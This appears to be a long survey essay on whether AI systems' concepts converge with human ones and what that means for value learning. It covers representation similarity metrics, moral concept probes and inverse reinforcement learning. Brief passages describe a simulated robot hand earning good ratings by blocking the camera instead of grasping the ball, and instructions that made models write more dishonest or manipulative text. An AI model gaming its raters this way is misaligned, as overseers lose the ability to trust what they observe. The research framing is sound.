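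This hypothesis is weaker than Wentworth's because it attributes convergence to similar pressures on learners, and not necessarily to the structure of the world. The match between learners' concepts may therefore be fragile. For example, image classifiers label ordinary photographs as people do, but tiny deliberate changes to a photograph of an apple can make them label it a toaster, even though people still see an apple.

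A reader who favoured natural abstractions replied that practically every learner faces the pressures that matter, which are to predict well and to save time and memory. If only systems with much more in common converged, the hypothesis would be weaker and less interesting. Another reader questioned whether any grouping of things is natural, since colours that are close together when measured by red, green and blue may be far apart when measured by hue, saturation and lightness. The answer was that work on natural abstractions uses information theory to avoid relying on any one set of measurements.

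*Abstractions are not Natural* is more sceptical. It attributes convergence almost entirely to similarities between the learners, and gives the example of a game on a grid of 36 black and white pixels. One player earns points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. If its program has to be short, it will probably use the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". A second player earns points for white pixels around the edge and black ones in the middle, so it will probably use "edge" and "middle". The two players have the same world, senses and memory limits, yet form different concepts. A player with unlimited memory could have a separate rule for each pixel and form no such concepts. You could exclude all these cases by requiring similar senses, limits and goals, but the hypothesis would then amount to little more than the claim that identical systems form the same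 concepts.

Wentworth answered that learners need to interact with mostly the same environment, but don't need the same senses. People cannot see infrared or radio waves, but both became useful concepts as our abilities grew. He also accepted that a finding that systems with different goals and constraints do not converge would clearly refute the hypothesis. The systems would need fairly general abilities, which the pixel players lack. A narrow agent may use only a few natural concepts, while a general one needs nearly all of them at some point. Even among narrow agents, he expects to find a discrete set of concepts rather than a continuous range of slightly different ones.

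### Scoring the agreement between models

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to measure convergence. It proposes that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even if one has learned from images and another from text, and that they are approaching a shared statistical model of reality.

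They tested this on 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. A vision model turns each image into a list of numbers, and a language model does the same with each caption. For each item i, you find the k items whose lists are most similar to its own, first in model A and then in model B. If these sets of neighbours are N_A(i) and N_B(i), the score is

s = (1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k, summed over all n items

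With k = 10, two unrelated models would score about 0.01. Scores rose as the language models became more capable, but only to 0.16, so the models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of items at once, so it is sensitive to their overall arrangement. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that the original study found only "a very weak trend" with CKA, and that there is still no consensus on what the models are converging to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that a probability distribution over the world is not a representation, so representations cannot converge to it.

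### What survives calibration

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. If a model represents each of n items with d numbers, its CKA score with an unrelated model grows roughly in proportion to d/n. Larger models also tend to have more layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models are more likely to get a good match by chance.

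Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the items so that captions no longer belonged to their images. They found the best match between layers again, and repeated this many times. They then set a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

s_cal = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

If τ is 0.20, for example, a raw score of 0.28 becomes 0.10.

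Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and they found no systematic increase in calibrated CKA with model size. For shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The models' representations increasingly matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were. They call this narrower claim the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*.

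Even the agreement on neighbours may be coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) compared one vision model with one language model as they enlarged the collection of items from 1,024 to 15 million. The overlap between the models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, the closest match to a picture of a car may be almost any other car, so the two models easily agree. In a large one, the vision model's closest match may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make.

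The overlap stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours instead of the nearest ten items. They concluded that the models share broad categories but arrange the items within each category differently. Stronger language models and richer captions did not eliminate this difference.

### Structure, distance and whether global convergence is still open

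Gröger and colleagues had compared a local measure that ignores distances with global measures that depend on them, so the measures differed in both scope and use of distances. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (September 2026), You, Jang and colleagues separated the two differences by using a global measure that ignores distances. They took each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items, and counted the links that two models' trees had in common.

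They also tested 204 model pairs and calibrated the scores. Tree overlap generally increased with model size, as neighbour overlap did, and the two had a rank correlation of 0.968. You and colleagues then required the distances to agree as well, by giving each shared link the weight

w = exp(−|log d_A − log d_B| / τ)

where d_A and d_B are its lengths in the two models, after rescaling, and a smaller τ (a different quantity from the threshold above) makes the test stricter. At τ = 0.01, a difference of just 1% in length cuts the weight to 0.37.

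| Strictness | Neighbour score kept | Tree score kept |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| τ = 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| τ = 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Any stricter test would lower the scores, so these percentages alone are weak evidence. The increase with model size also flattened out, which is more informative. You et al. concluded that models converge on which items are connected, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

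Shi, Han and colleagues disputed both this conclusion and the one from February in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026). The tree always links an item to its nearest neighbour, and about 88% of the links the models shared were of this kind, so tree overlap mostly measures local agreement again. The models shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this increased with model size.

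They also found that calibration itself can remove a trend. The threshold τ depends mainly on the layers that score highest by chance, which may not be the layers with the best real match. If the chance scores grow faster with model size than the real ones, the calibrated score falls even as the raw score rises. This table shows the rank correlation between CKA and language model size in four model families, where 1 means that the score rises with every increase in size and −1 that it always falls:

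| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues instead used a layer chosen in advance, either the middle or the last, calibration did not reverse the trend in any family. They conclude that the question of global convergence "remains open". Their own trends are also fragile, because the LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA results each rest on three model sizes, and rescaling the BLOOMZ data differently reversed the middle-layer trends for both CKA and shared neighbours.

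The *Lattice Representation Hypothesis* is a proposed explanation for the conflicting studies. Tests of agreement differ in strength, so two models can pass a weak test and fail a stronger one. Two models that agree on every distance must also agree on every neighbour, but the reverse does not hold. Some tests cannot be ranked against each other, because matching trees do not guarantee matching neighbours, or the reverse. Agreement between two models is therefore the whole set of tests they pass, and no single score can settle whether they have converged.

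The convergent abstraction hypothesis also holds that training affects which tests two models will reliably pass. In a simplified mathematical setting, Shi and colleagues gave pairs of learners data from the same source but different training objectives. With 2^28 examples, none of 96 pairs agreed exactly on the order of the distances among eight test items. With 2^34 examples, 94 pairs did, but more data did not make the distances themselves match. This fits the hypothesis well, because the learners shared some structure while their different objectives kept them from sharing the rest. Real vision and language models differ in more ways than this, where the distances change but their order stays the same.

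### Models that learned from the same people

All these scores compare models with one another, and the models learned largely from things that people made or chose. People wrote the text and took many of the photographs. Some vision models learned from human labels, and others from captioned pictures. The test items were images and captions that people had chosen for Wikipedia. The models may therefore agree because they all learned from human data. Gröger and colleagues note that earlier researchers had named shared training data as one cause of convergence.

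Wentworth, proponents of the convergent abstraction hypothesis and the sceptics would all expect some agreement under these conditions, and so would Yudkowsky, at least for cars and other physical things. The measurements therefore give little reason to prefer one position. A better test would compare capable systems that had learned about the same world from very different data and for different purposes. The main language models in these studies also date from 2023 or earlier, although Koepke and colleagues tested newer ones and found the rise in agreement had levelled off.

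Where the models disagree also matters for value learning. A broad category such as "calm person in a bed" could include both a patient who is well and one under permanent sedation. If medical concepts behave like the Wikipedia items, two models could share that category but differ in which of its members they treat as similar. An AI meant to pursue wellness must be able to tell such patients apart.

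### Whether "good" is such a concept

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* applies its distinction to moral concepts. The behaviour of Claude Opus 3, a model Anthropic released in 2024, has led some people to think that training can find a general and perhaps natural concept of good. If the concept is natural, handing important decisions to AIs that have learned it would be safer, and retraining them towards narrower human goals might even do harm.

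If the concept is only convergent, the AI and people could agree about a great many cases and still disagree under strong optimisation. The AI might be genuinely good in ordinary use but become unreliable once much depended on exactly what it meant by "good". The author does not know whether the concept is only convergent, and worries that the AI could look the same from the outside either way.

A reader otherwise sympathetic to natural abstractions guessed that "good" is not one, though it might be natural for a system that has to predict people. Another reader pointed to research that traces human moral instincts to life in large groups of mostly unrelated primates. If so, human cultures would converge on similar ideas of good, while intelligent creatures that lived like ants might not.

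Someone else replied that instincts and concepts are different. People are neither completely selfish nor completely altruistic, yet they understand both ideas. By the same reasoning, an AI with no moral instincts could still understand what people mean by "good".

Training strongly pushes a language model to learn how people use the word "good", because the word and the arguments about it appear throughout the training data. This would give the model a concept of what people call good, even if no alien would form one. It might be enough for the two-step recipe. But the training data show how people apply the word to cases they have already thought about, so the concept may not fit new ones.

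## How far language models' concepts match human ones

Psychologists study people's concepts by asking them what a word brings to mind or how typical something is of a category. Language models can do the same tasks, so researchers can compare the models directly with people instead of with one another.

### Listing properties and rating words

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 language models on a task that people had done in an earlier study. Each model listed four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns, and repeated the whole task ten times. For "art", for example, a person might think of a painting, a favourite concert or a feeling of awe. A separate model sorted the answers into four categories: sensations and movements, emotions and other inner states, social matters, and associations between words.

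For each category, Chlapanis and colleagues correlated the model's share of answers with people's share across all the nouns, then averaged the four correlations. A score of 1 means the two shares rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. A second experiment used different words, categories and participants. A third replaced the lists with ratings, in which models scored each noun from 1 to 7 on named dimensions such as emotion, morality and colour.

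| Task | Best model | Two groups of people |
|---|---|---|
| List properties of 293 nouns | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| List properties of 235 abstract words | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| Rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions | 0.76 | 0.87 |

When listing properties, the models gave more word associations than people did, and fewer emotions and inner states. They mentioned sensations about as often as people, but for different nouns. Larger models did no better. GPT-5.4 scored 0.30, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored about 0.26. The models resembled one another much more than they resembled people, which Chlapanis and colleagues think may partly reflect overlapping training data.

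The human scores are a demanding standard because they come from comparing the average answers of two groups, and one person's four answers would match a group's average less well. But the models agree with one another, and they should disagree if each were like one unusual person.

In the rating task, the best model came within about 0.1 of the human score, and larger models did better. On the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, models reached 78% of the human score when rating and only 32% when listing, so the choice of words does not explain the difference between the tasks. The models have much of the information that people use, but they don't use it in the same way when they answer freely. For example, a model might rate "justice" as strongly related to emotion, but list "law", "court", "rights" and "equality".

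An AI that makes its own plans can go wrong if it applies a concept only when asked. For example, a hospital AI might correctly rate how frightened a patient is whenever a nurse asks, yet leave the patient's fear out of the treatment plan.

Models and people can also give different free answers when their underlying concepts are much the same. *The One-Word Census* (2026) collected answers from 105 models told to name one member of a category, and compared them with older surveys of people. In the 14 categories with full human data, the models' most common answer made up 75% of their answers, while people's most common answer made up 34% of theirs. The two groups shared a top answer in only five categories, but at least one person had also given 92% of the models' answers. The models mostly agreed with people about what belonged in each category, but differed in which member they picked.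 *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) likewise found low agreement between people's and models' examples, though agreement varied a lot by subject.

### Category boundaries and typical members

People judge how typical something is of a category as well as whether it belongs to it. For example, they consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. According to *prototype theory*, which the psychologist Eleanor Rosch developed in the 1970s, people organise a concept around its most typical members and judge new cases by how closely they resemble them.

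Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared more than 40 models with three classic studies of human categories, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories. They took each model's *embedding* of an item, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, and used an algorithm to group similar embeddings. They scored the match with human categories on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, a much older and smaller model, scored 0.60, matching or beating some models a hundred times its size.

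Shani and colleagues tested typicality by measuring how similar each item's embedding was to that of its category name, such as "robin" to "bird". They then compared the order of these similarities with the order of people's typicality ratings. The rank correlation was below 0.2 for most models and 0.38 for BERT. The layers that best separated categories matched these ratings less closely than the input layer did.

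Order within a category matters for value learning. A model that sorted every recovering patient correctly could still rank the permanently sedated one highest.

But Shani and colleagues did not test what the models would answer if asked which bird was more typical. Their main typicality results also come from the input layer, where the model has not yet processed any context. They had to leave out closed models such as GPT-5 because they needed access to the embeddings.

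They also argue that models compress information more aggressively than people do. They scored each way of grouping the items by

L = I(X; C) + β · D

where I(X; C) is how much an item's group C reveals about which item X it is, D is the average squared distance from an item to the centre of its group, and β sets the weight of D. Lower scores are better, and the models' groups scored lower than the human categories. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since the algorithm that formed the models' groups works by reducing D.

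Another weakness of questions about typical members is that a model may have seen "a car is a vehicle" many times, so a correct answer is weak evidence about its concept of a vehicle. In *Investigating Concept Alignment Using Implausible Category Members*, Rane, Lake and Griffiths (2026) therefore asked people and models questions that few people would ever write down, such as "Is an olive a vehicle?" They paired objects from a classic study by Rosch and Carolyn Mervis with both right and wrong categories.

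Some models counted "words" as vehicles or clothing, called several vegetables fruit, and classed objects from other categories as weapons. Some of these answers may follow a different standard from the one people used, since botanists count a tomato as a fruit and many ordinary objects can serve as weapons. It is much harder to find a standard by which words are vehicles. Rane and colleagues also showed that such mismatches can lead to problematic behaviour in later tasks.

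### Instructions with side effects

How a model responds to a word in an instruction also shows its concept of that word. In *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025) developed a method to find words whose effects would surprise people. They tested it on two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

The method has a model write an ordinary article and an "enthusiastic" one. It then calculates how the model's representation of the ordinary prompt would have to change to make the enthusiastic article more likely. The average change over 100 prompts represents what "enthusiastic" means to the model in practice. If two words produce very similar changes, the method predicts that asking for one will also produce the other.

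Three people then judged whether they would expect each predicted effect, and Jones and colleagues kept only the pairs on which all three agreed. If the people had ruled out an effect that the method predicted, it was a candidate for an unwanted side effect. To check the candidates, Jones and colleagues had the model write with and without the instruction, and GPT-4 judged which text showed more of the side effect. These are some of the results:

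| Model | Instruction | Side effect | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Write an enthusiastic piece | More dishonest | 97% |
| Llama 3 8B | Write a humorous piece | More inaccurate | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | Write a playful piece | More harmful | 95% |
| Mistral 7B | Write a witty piece | More disrespectful | 98% |
| Mistral 7B | Edit an answer to promote the "value of freedom" | More manipulative | 85% |

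In one case, Llama wrote two articles about the latest findings of the James Webb Space Telescope. The ordinary one began with a general description of the telescope. The enthusiastic one announced that the telescope had detected water vapour in the atmosphere of Mars, a possible sign of life.

The phrase "value of freedom" comes from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023. A model trained with such a constitution edits its own answers to fit the principles, then trains on the edited versions. If the edits made the answers more manipulative, the training would reinforce the manipulation too. A second AI might miss this, because it could judge a dishonest article to be suitably enthusiastic.

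The percentages measure how often one text was worse than the other, and the difference may often have been small. Jones and colleagues were also looking for bad cases, so most instructions will have milder effects. Still, their method was good at finding bad cases. For Llama's writing, 57% of the side effects they checked appeared at least 90% of the time, compared with 10% when they picked pairs using only people's expectations.

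These results do not establish that Llama has the wrong concept of enthusiasm. Enthusiastic articles on the internet often exaggerate, and the model may have accurately learned how they read, while the user wanted something else. Jones and colleagues did not investigate the causes. Whatever the cause, someone who relies on the instruction gets text they did not want.

### Two verdicts on moral concepts

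Research results on moral concepts seem to conflict. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) concludes that models represent morality much as people do. Its tests are based on moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

For each moral foundation, researchers ran about 200 short scenarios through 14 models and averaged each model's activations. They subtracted the average for other scenarios to get a direction that represented the foundation. They then gave the models Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation, and measured how far each post's activations pointed in that direction.

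Seven of the models had been trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions. In all seven, all five foundations still differed from a baseline of ordinary social norms. Further training strengthened some of these differences and weakened others, but did not create them.

Some of the differences were small, however. Even at the layer where the difference was largest, a foundation's scores differed from the baseline's by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. In the weakest cases, a post about the foundation would outscore a baseline post only slightly more than 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

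*Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026) reached a much more negative conclusion after applying prototype theory to moral concepts in 23 models. The models' representations often failed to separate opposite moral categories, and failed to preserve which cases people consider typical within a category. Neither larger size nor alignment training removed these problems. An earlier paper from the same group, *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models* (Li, Teng and Wang, 2026), drew on Social Chemistry 101, a collection of people's judgements about everyday behaviour, and called the pattern "moral indifference".

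Both conclusions can be right, partly because the groups tested different distinctions. Yu and colleagues tested whether a model's activations show which moral concern a text involves, such as care or loyalty. Li and colleagues tested whether the representations distinguish opposites within the same concern. For example, a post about comforting a child and a post about hitting one both involve care.

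The groups also looked at different aspects of the representations. Yu and colleagues looked for a single direction that carries the information, while Li and colleagues studied how the representations as a whole are arranged. A model can have a very clear direction for kindness and still arrange its cases mainly by subject. Suppose it represents three cases with three numbers each (all invented):

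| Case | Hospitals | Money | Kind (+) or cruel (−) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse comforts a patient | 10 | 0 | +1 |
| A nurse hits a patient | 10 | 0 | −1 |
| A man returns a lost wallet | 0 | 10 | +1 |

Cosine similarity, a common measure, is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. It is 99/101, or about 0.98, for the two nurses, and 1/101, or about 0.01, for the kind nurse and the honest man. Overall similarity therefore groups the kind nurse with the cruel one, but a probe that uses only the last column separates kindness from cruelty perfectly.

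Real models seem to have something like that last column. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) found a direction in each of three models that tracked whether the model was dealing with an acceptable or unacceptable act, with a correlation above 0.85. This direction was almost completely separate from another that tracked whether the moral reasoning appealed to rules or to consequences.

It is less clear that models organise the foundations as the theory predicts. The theory groups care and fairness together, apart from loyalty, authority and sanctity. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trained a probe for each of these and for a sixth foundation, liberty. The six probes' directions overlapped somewhat, so they were related but distinct, and they showed no sign of the predicted grouping. However, the test had little power to detect it, because there were only ten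 possible ways to split the foundations and even a perfect match would have had a one-in-ten chance of arising at random.

### Concepts that a probe can read and concepts that a model uses

A concept is *decodable* if a probe can read it from a model's activations. The model *uses* the concept if its behaviour depends on the part of the activations that the probe reads. A concept can be decodable without being used, as with the hallucination probes on Gemma.

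A probe may not have found the right concept. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) trained probes on six models to recognise five kinds of ethical question, including questions about duty, justice and virtue. The probes partly relied on superficial features of how the test questions were written. A probe trained on commonsense morality also failed badly on questions about justice. Yu and colleagues' scenarios could have had similar quirks, so there was good reason to test the directions on Reddit posts, which other people had written for other purposes.

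*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* used interventions to test whether 13 models use their concepts of six moral systems. Each system had its own direction, so a probe could tell utilitarianism from an ethics of duty. But in the interventions, one system's direction could largely substitute for another's, though some substitutions worked better than others. The models' judgements seem to have depended mostly on a shared signal of approval. An engineer who attached a goal to the "duty" direction might therefore get something close to general approval. *Rule vs. Consequence* reports a more encouraging result. In its three models, changing the direction for reasoning style had a large effect that was specific to how a case was framed.

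Yu and colleagues also added a foundation's direction to the models' activations. The models' answers to a moral questionnaire shifted steadily with the amount added in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. This shows that the directions can influence answers, but it is weaker evidence that the models normally rely on them, because adding a large amount may put a model in a state it would never reach on its own. Chlapanis and colleagues found internal features in two Gemma 3 models that tracked people's ratings of words, and they could make a model list more social properties by amplifying one of them. They treated the amplification only as a check that they had labelled the feature correctly, because forcing a feature to be active overrides the way the model normally works.

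Removing a concept can be more informative because it shows what the model does without it. *Value Entanglement*, by Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, compared how models represent two kinds of "good", morally good and grammatically correct. In some models, a sentence's moral content affected the representation of its grammar much more than it would for people. This excess influence disappeared when the researchers removed the moral direction. These models used a moral concept, but they also used it where people would not.

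A model can also learn to give the right moral answers without reorganising its concepts. Li and colleagues trained models in two ways on the same 251,334 human moral judgements. Ordinary training on responses taught the models to give the intended judgements, but it left the arrangement of their moral categories largely unchanged and made them easier to trick into harmful answers. The other method changed the representations directly, without training on any responses. It improved the stated judgements less but consistently made the models harder to trick. Someone who tested only the stated judgements would therefore have preferred the less robust models. The two methods differ in other ways too, so better-organised categories may not fully explain the difference in robustness.

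## Errors in learning values when the concepts differ

An AI can try to learn what people want by watching what they do. The standard method, *inverse reinforcement learning*, looks for a reward that would explain a person's behaviour. This is more useful than copying the behaviour, because the AI can apply the reward in new situations. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an AI that sees someone avoid spinach at home and can then predict what she will do when a restaurant serves it.

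Let R be a possible reward and ζ a record of the states s a person was in and the actions a she took. Let T be the *dynamics* of the task, which give the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The AI calculates

P(R | ζ) ∝ P(R) · Π π(a | s; R, T), multiplied over every step in ζ

where π is the probability that someone who wants R would take action a in state s. The usual assumption is that she nearly always takes the best action, with occasional random mistakes.

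"Best" here means best according to T, the AI's account of the task. If the person sees the task differently, the AI will attribute the difference to what she wants. For example, someone who doesn't know what a bike lane is may stand in one, and the AI may conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her.

### Alice and the unlocked building

People simplify tasks in order to plan, and the simplified version, called a *construal*, may leave out concepts that matter. Rane and colleagues represent a construal as a second set of dynamics, T̃, which the person uses for planning instead of T.

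In their example, Alice wants coffee. She much prefers a family bakery to a fast food restaurant, where she would have to queue and overpay. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building. The building is unlocked, but Alice doesn't know that, so she goes to the fast food restaurant. An AI that assumes she knows the building is unlocked will conclude that she prefers the fast food restaurant.

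Rane and colleagues' solution is to infer the reward and the construal together:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(R, T̃) · Π π(a | s; R, T̃)

Suppose Alice makes three trips. On the first, the bakery is on an open street and she goes there. On the other two it is in a courtyard and she gets fast food. Suppose also that she picks her favourite 95% of the time when she thinks she can reach both places. The numbers are invented:

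| Alice prefers | Knows about unlocked buildings | Probability of her three choices |
|---|---|---|
| The bakery | Yes | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.002 |
| The bakery | No | 0.95 × 1 × 1 = 0.95 |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.045 |
| Fast food | No | 0.05 × 1 × 1 = 0.05 |

The standard method uses only the two "yes" rows. If both preferences seemed equally likely at first, the method gives a 95% probability that Alice prefers fast food. An AI that uses all four rows and starts with a 50% chance that she knows about the buildings gives a 91% probability that she prefers the bakery.

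Most of the difference comes from the first trip. Without it, the second AI would also favour fast food, though with a probability of only 65%. Considering construals makes an AI less confident about ambiguous behaviour, but to find out what Alice wants, it still has to see her choose between options she knows she has.

### Simulations and an experiment with people

Rane and colleagues tested the two methods in three grid worlds. Each had a pink goal, a yellow goal and square blocks that stood for buildings. Some blocks had pale notches that a walker could pass through. The simulated walkers preferred either pink or yellow, and either understood the notches or treated every block as solid. These combinations made four scenarios, and twelve paths across the three worlds.

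When the walker understood the notches, both methods worked about equally well. They differed on a walker who preferred pink but did not understand the notches, and so reached the pink goal in only one of the three grids. The standard method inferred with high confidence that this walker preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred a preference for pink.

One hundred people then watched the same paths and judged which goal each walker preferred. In the hard case, 70% were right, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three scenarios. Their average answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and 0.76 with the standard method's. But each correlation is based on only four scenarios, and the lower one is not statistically significant.

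The instructions also told participants that walkers might not notice the notches and so might think a goal was out of reach. The experiment shows that people can reason about construals when someone points out the possibility, but they may not do so unprompted. The joint method had similar help because its designers programmed in the right alternative construal. Rane and colleagues accept that such a simple model would not be enough in the real world, where people can misunderstand a situation in countless ways.

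### Why not infer everything at once?

Earlier researchers had found the same kind of error when people misunderstand physics. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft with thrusters. The players often crashed, apparently because they underestimated gravity. Reddy and colleagues estimated the physics under which each player's actions would make sense, and it matched a slower version of the game. They then used this estimate to work out where the player was trying to go and adjusted the controls to match. Players landed successfully more often and crashed less.

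Reddy and colleagues estimated the players' beliefs from tasks whose goals the researchers already knew. In a separate simulation, a method that tried to learn beliefs and rewards at the same time did much worse. One reason is that many combinations of beliefs and rewards can explain the same actions. If you see someone perform only one task, you can explain anything she does by supposing she believes every action leads straight to the goal.

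Joint inference can work when there are few possibilities to consider. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) recovered both the reward and the internal model of simulated agents looking for food, but it only had to estimate parameters relevant to that task. Rane and colleagues likewise had a short list of construals. A longer list is more likely to include the right construal, but also more likely to include a wrong one that fits.

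### How much reward an AI could lose

Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on the cost of ignoring construals. Let v₁ be the total reward an AI can expect if it learns with the right construal, and v₂ the total if it assumes the person plans with T. Both totals discount future rewards, so that a reward n steps away counts γⁿ times as much as one now. The limit is

|v₁ − v₂| ≤ γ · R_max · d / (1 − γ)²

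R_max is the size of the largest reward. The mismatch d measures how much T and T̃ differ on the results of an action. For each action in each state, you add up the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each next state, and d is the largest sum. It is 0 if the dynamics are identical and 2 if, for even one action in one state, T and T̃ have no possible next state in common.

With γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, the limit is 90d. Suppose each action either succeeds or fails, and the person's estimate of the chance of success is off by at most one percentage point. Then d = 0.02, and the gap can be at most 1.8. Total reward in this case always lies between −10 and 10, so no gap can exceed 20, and the limit is informative only when d is below about 0.22. When d = 2, for example, the limit is 180.

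Alice's mismatch, d, is 2 because she is certain that she can't walk into the building, when she certainly can. Since d depends only on the worst disagreement, being wrong about one door is enough to make it 2. Many missing concepts will probably have the same effect, because someone who lacks a concept is often sure of something false. So we can't use the formula to work out how serious the error in Rane and colleagues' example could be.

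Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020) proved the bound in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* for an expert who acts in a different environment from the AI, such as a driver who demonstrates in a car with different technical characteristics. Alice walks through the same city that the AI sees, and only her plans assume different dynamics. Rane and colleagues apply the bound to her situation without a new proof.

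One of Viano and colleagues' examples shows how a small mismatch can cause harm. An expert always aims for a good place but accidentally ends up in a bad one 1% of the time. An AI in an environment without such accidents tries to match the expert's record, so it deliberately goes to the bad place 1% of the time. Here d is again 0.02, and with γ = 0.9 the AI loses 0.18, a tenth of the formula's upper bound.

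### Drivers who overlook ice

An AI that infers the wrong reward might still predict behaviour well. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) tested this with simulated drivers in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*. Each driver pays attention to a set of objects, called a construal, and weighs the effort of keeping track of them against how well a plan based on them would work. The driver also has habits, such as a tendency to overlook ice.

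In one scenario, a driver with this habit crossed two patches of ice between traffic cones about equally often. Banerjee and colleagues gave a standard learner the driver's true reward and let it add a bonus for driving on such patches and adjust its estimates of how random and how short-sighted the driver was. The best fit was still poor. The learner's imitation of the driver sometimes failed to reach its destination and mostly avoided the second patch. A reward with a separate bonus for every move on every square could have fitted the data, but it would be useless on another road.

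Banerjee and colleagues' method inferred the drivers' habits instead. It worked for 215 simulated drivers in ten real traffic scenes, using about 12 minutes of driving from each. But in a simpler grid world, the most dangerous habits were the hardest to detect. A driver who tends to overlook parked cars will usually notice them anyway, because hitting one is so bad.

This method requires knowing the reward in advance, and the study did not include a test on human drivers. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related approach that does not assume a particular reward. It checks whether some reward would make a person's choices reasonable, given the effort that attention takes.

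### When people misjudge what an AI did

People also train AIs by rating their behaviour, and they can misunderstand what they are rating. In one case from 2017, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes gave it good ratings when it had only moved between the ball and the camera. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes treating such a rating as a rating of what the person believed had happened. The AI would then learn that people want it to grasp the ball.

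Their theory assumes that a person judges behaviour by a list of features. Each feature i has a weight rᵢ, which is how much she likes it. If λᵢ(ξ) is how strongly the feature is present in behaviour ξ, the true value of the behaviour to her is

G(ξ) = Σ λᵢ(ξ) · rᵢ

But she sees only an observation o, such as a video, and believes that the feature is present with strength εᵢ(o). Her rating is therefore

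F(o) = Σ εᵢ(o) · rᵢ

A *belief model* consists of the list of features, the true strengths λ, the believed strengths ε, and anything known in advance about the weights.

Suppose a hospital AI learns from the ratings a daughter gives after video calls with her father. She gives each unit of pain a weight of −3 and each unit of fear a weight of −1, but the AI doesn't know the weights. On the second call, her father hides his fear.

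| Call | True pain and fear | What she believes | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | −3 |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 0 | −6 |
| 3 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | −1 |

From the first two calls alone, an AI that assumes she saw the truth will conclude that pain has a weight of −3 and fear has a weight of 0, meaning she doesn't mind if her father is afraid. An AI that knows what she believed will see that it can't learn anything about fear from these calls, because she didn't think he was afraid in either one. It then learns the correct weight of −1 from the third call. It can also work out that the second call was worth −9 by her own standards, although she rated it −6.

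Lang and Forré use *ambiguity* to mean what the ratings leave undetermined. A change δ to the weights leaves all her ratings the same if Σ εᵢ(o) · δᵢ = 0 for every observation o. The ambiguity is the set of differences Σ λᵢ(ξ) · δᵢ that all such changes make to the value of actual behaviour. After two calls, it includes the difference made by any change to the weight of fear.

The belief model is *complete* if there is no ambiguity. When nothing is known about the weights in advance, the model is complete exactly when the true features of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum of the features the evaluator believed she saw in various observations. The model can therefore be complete even if she makes mistakes, as long as she sometimes recognises each thing that matters. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a reviewer misses a security flaw in a program, so the ratings are consistent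 with both liking and disliking security flaws. Adding another program with a flaw the reviewer notices removes the ambiguity, even though the reviewer still misjudges the first program.

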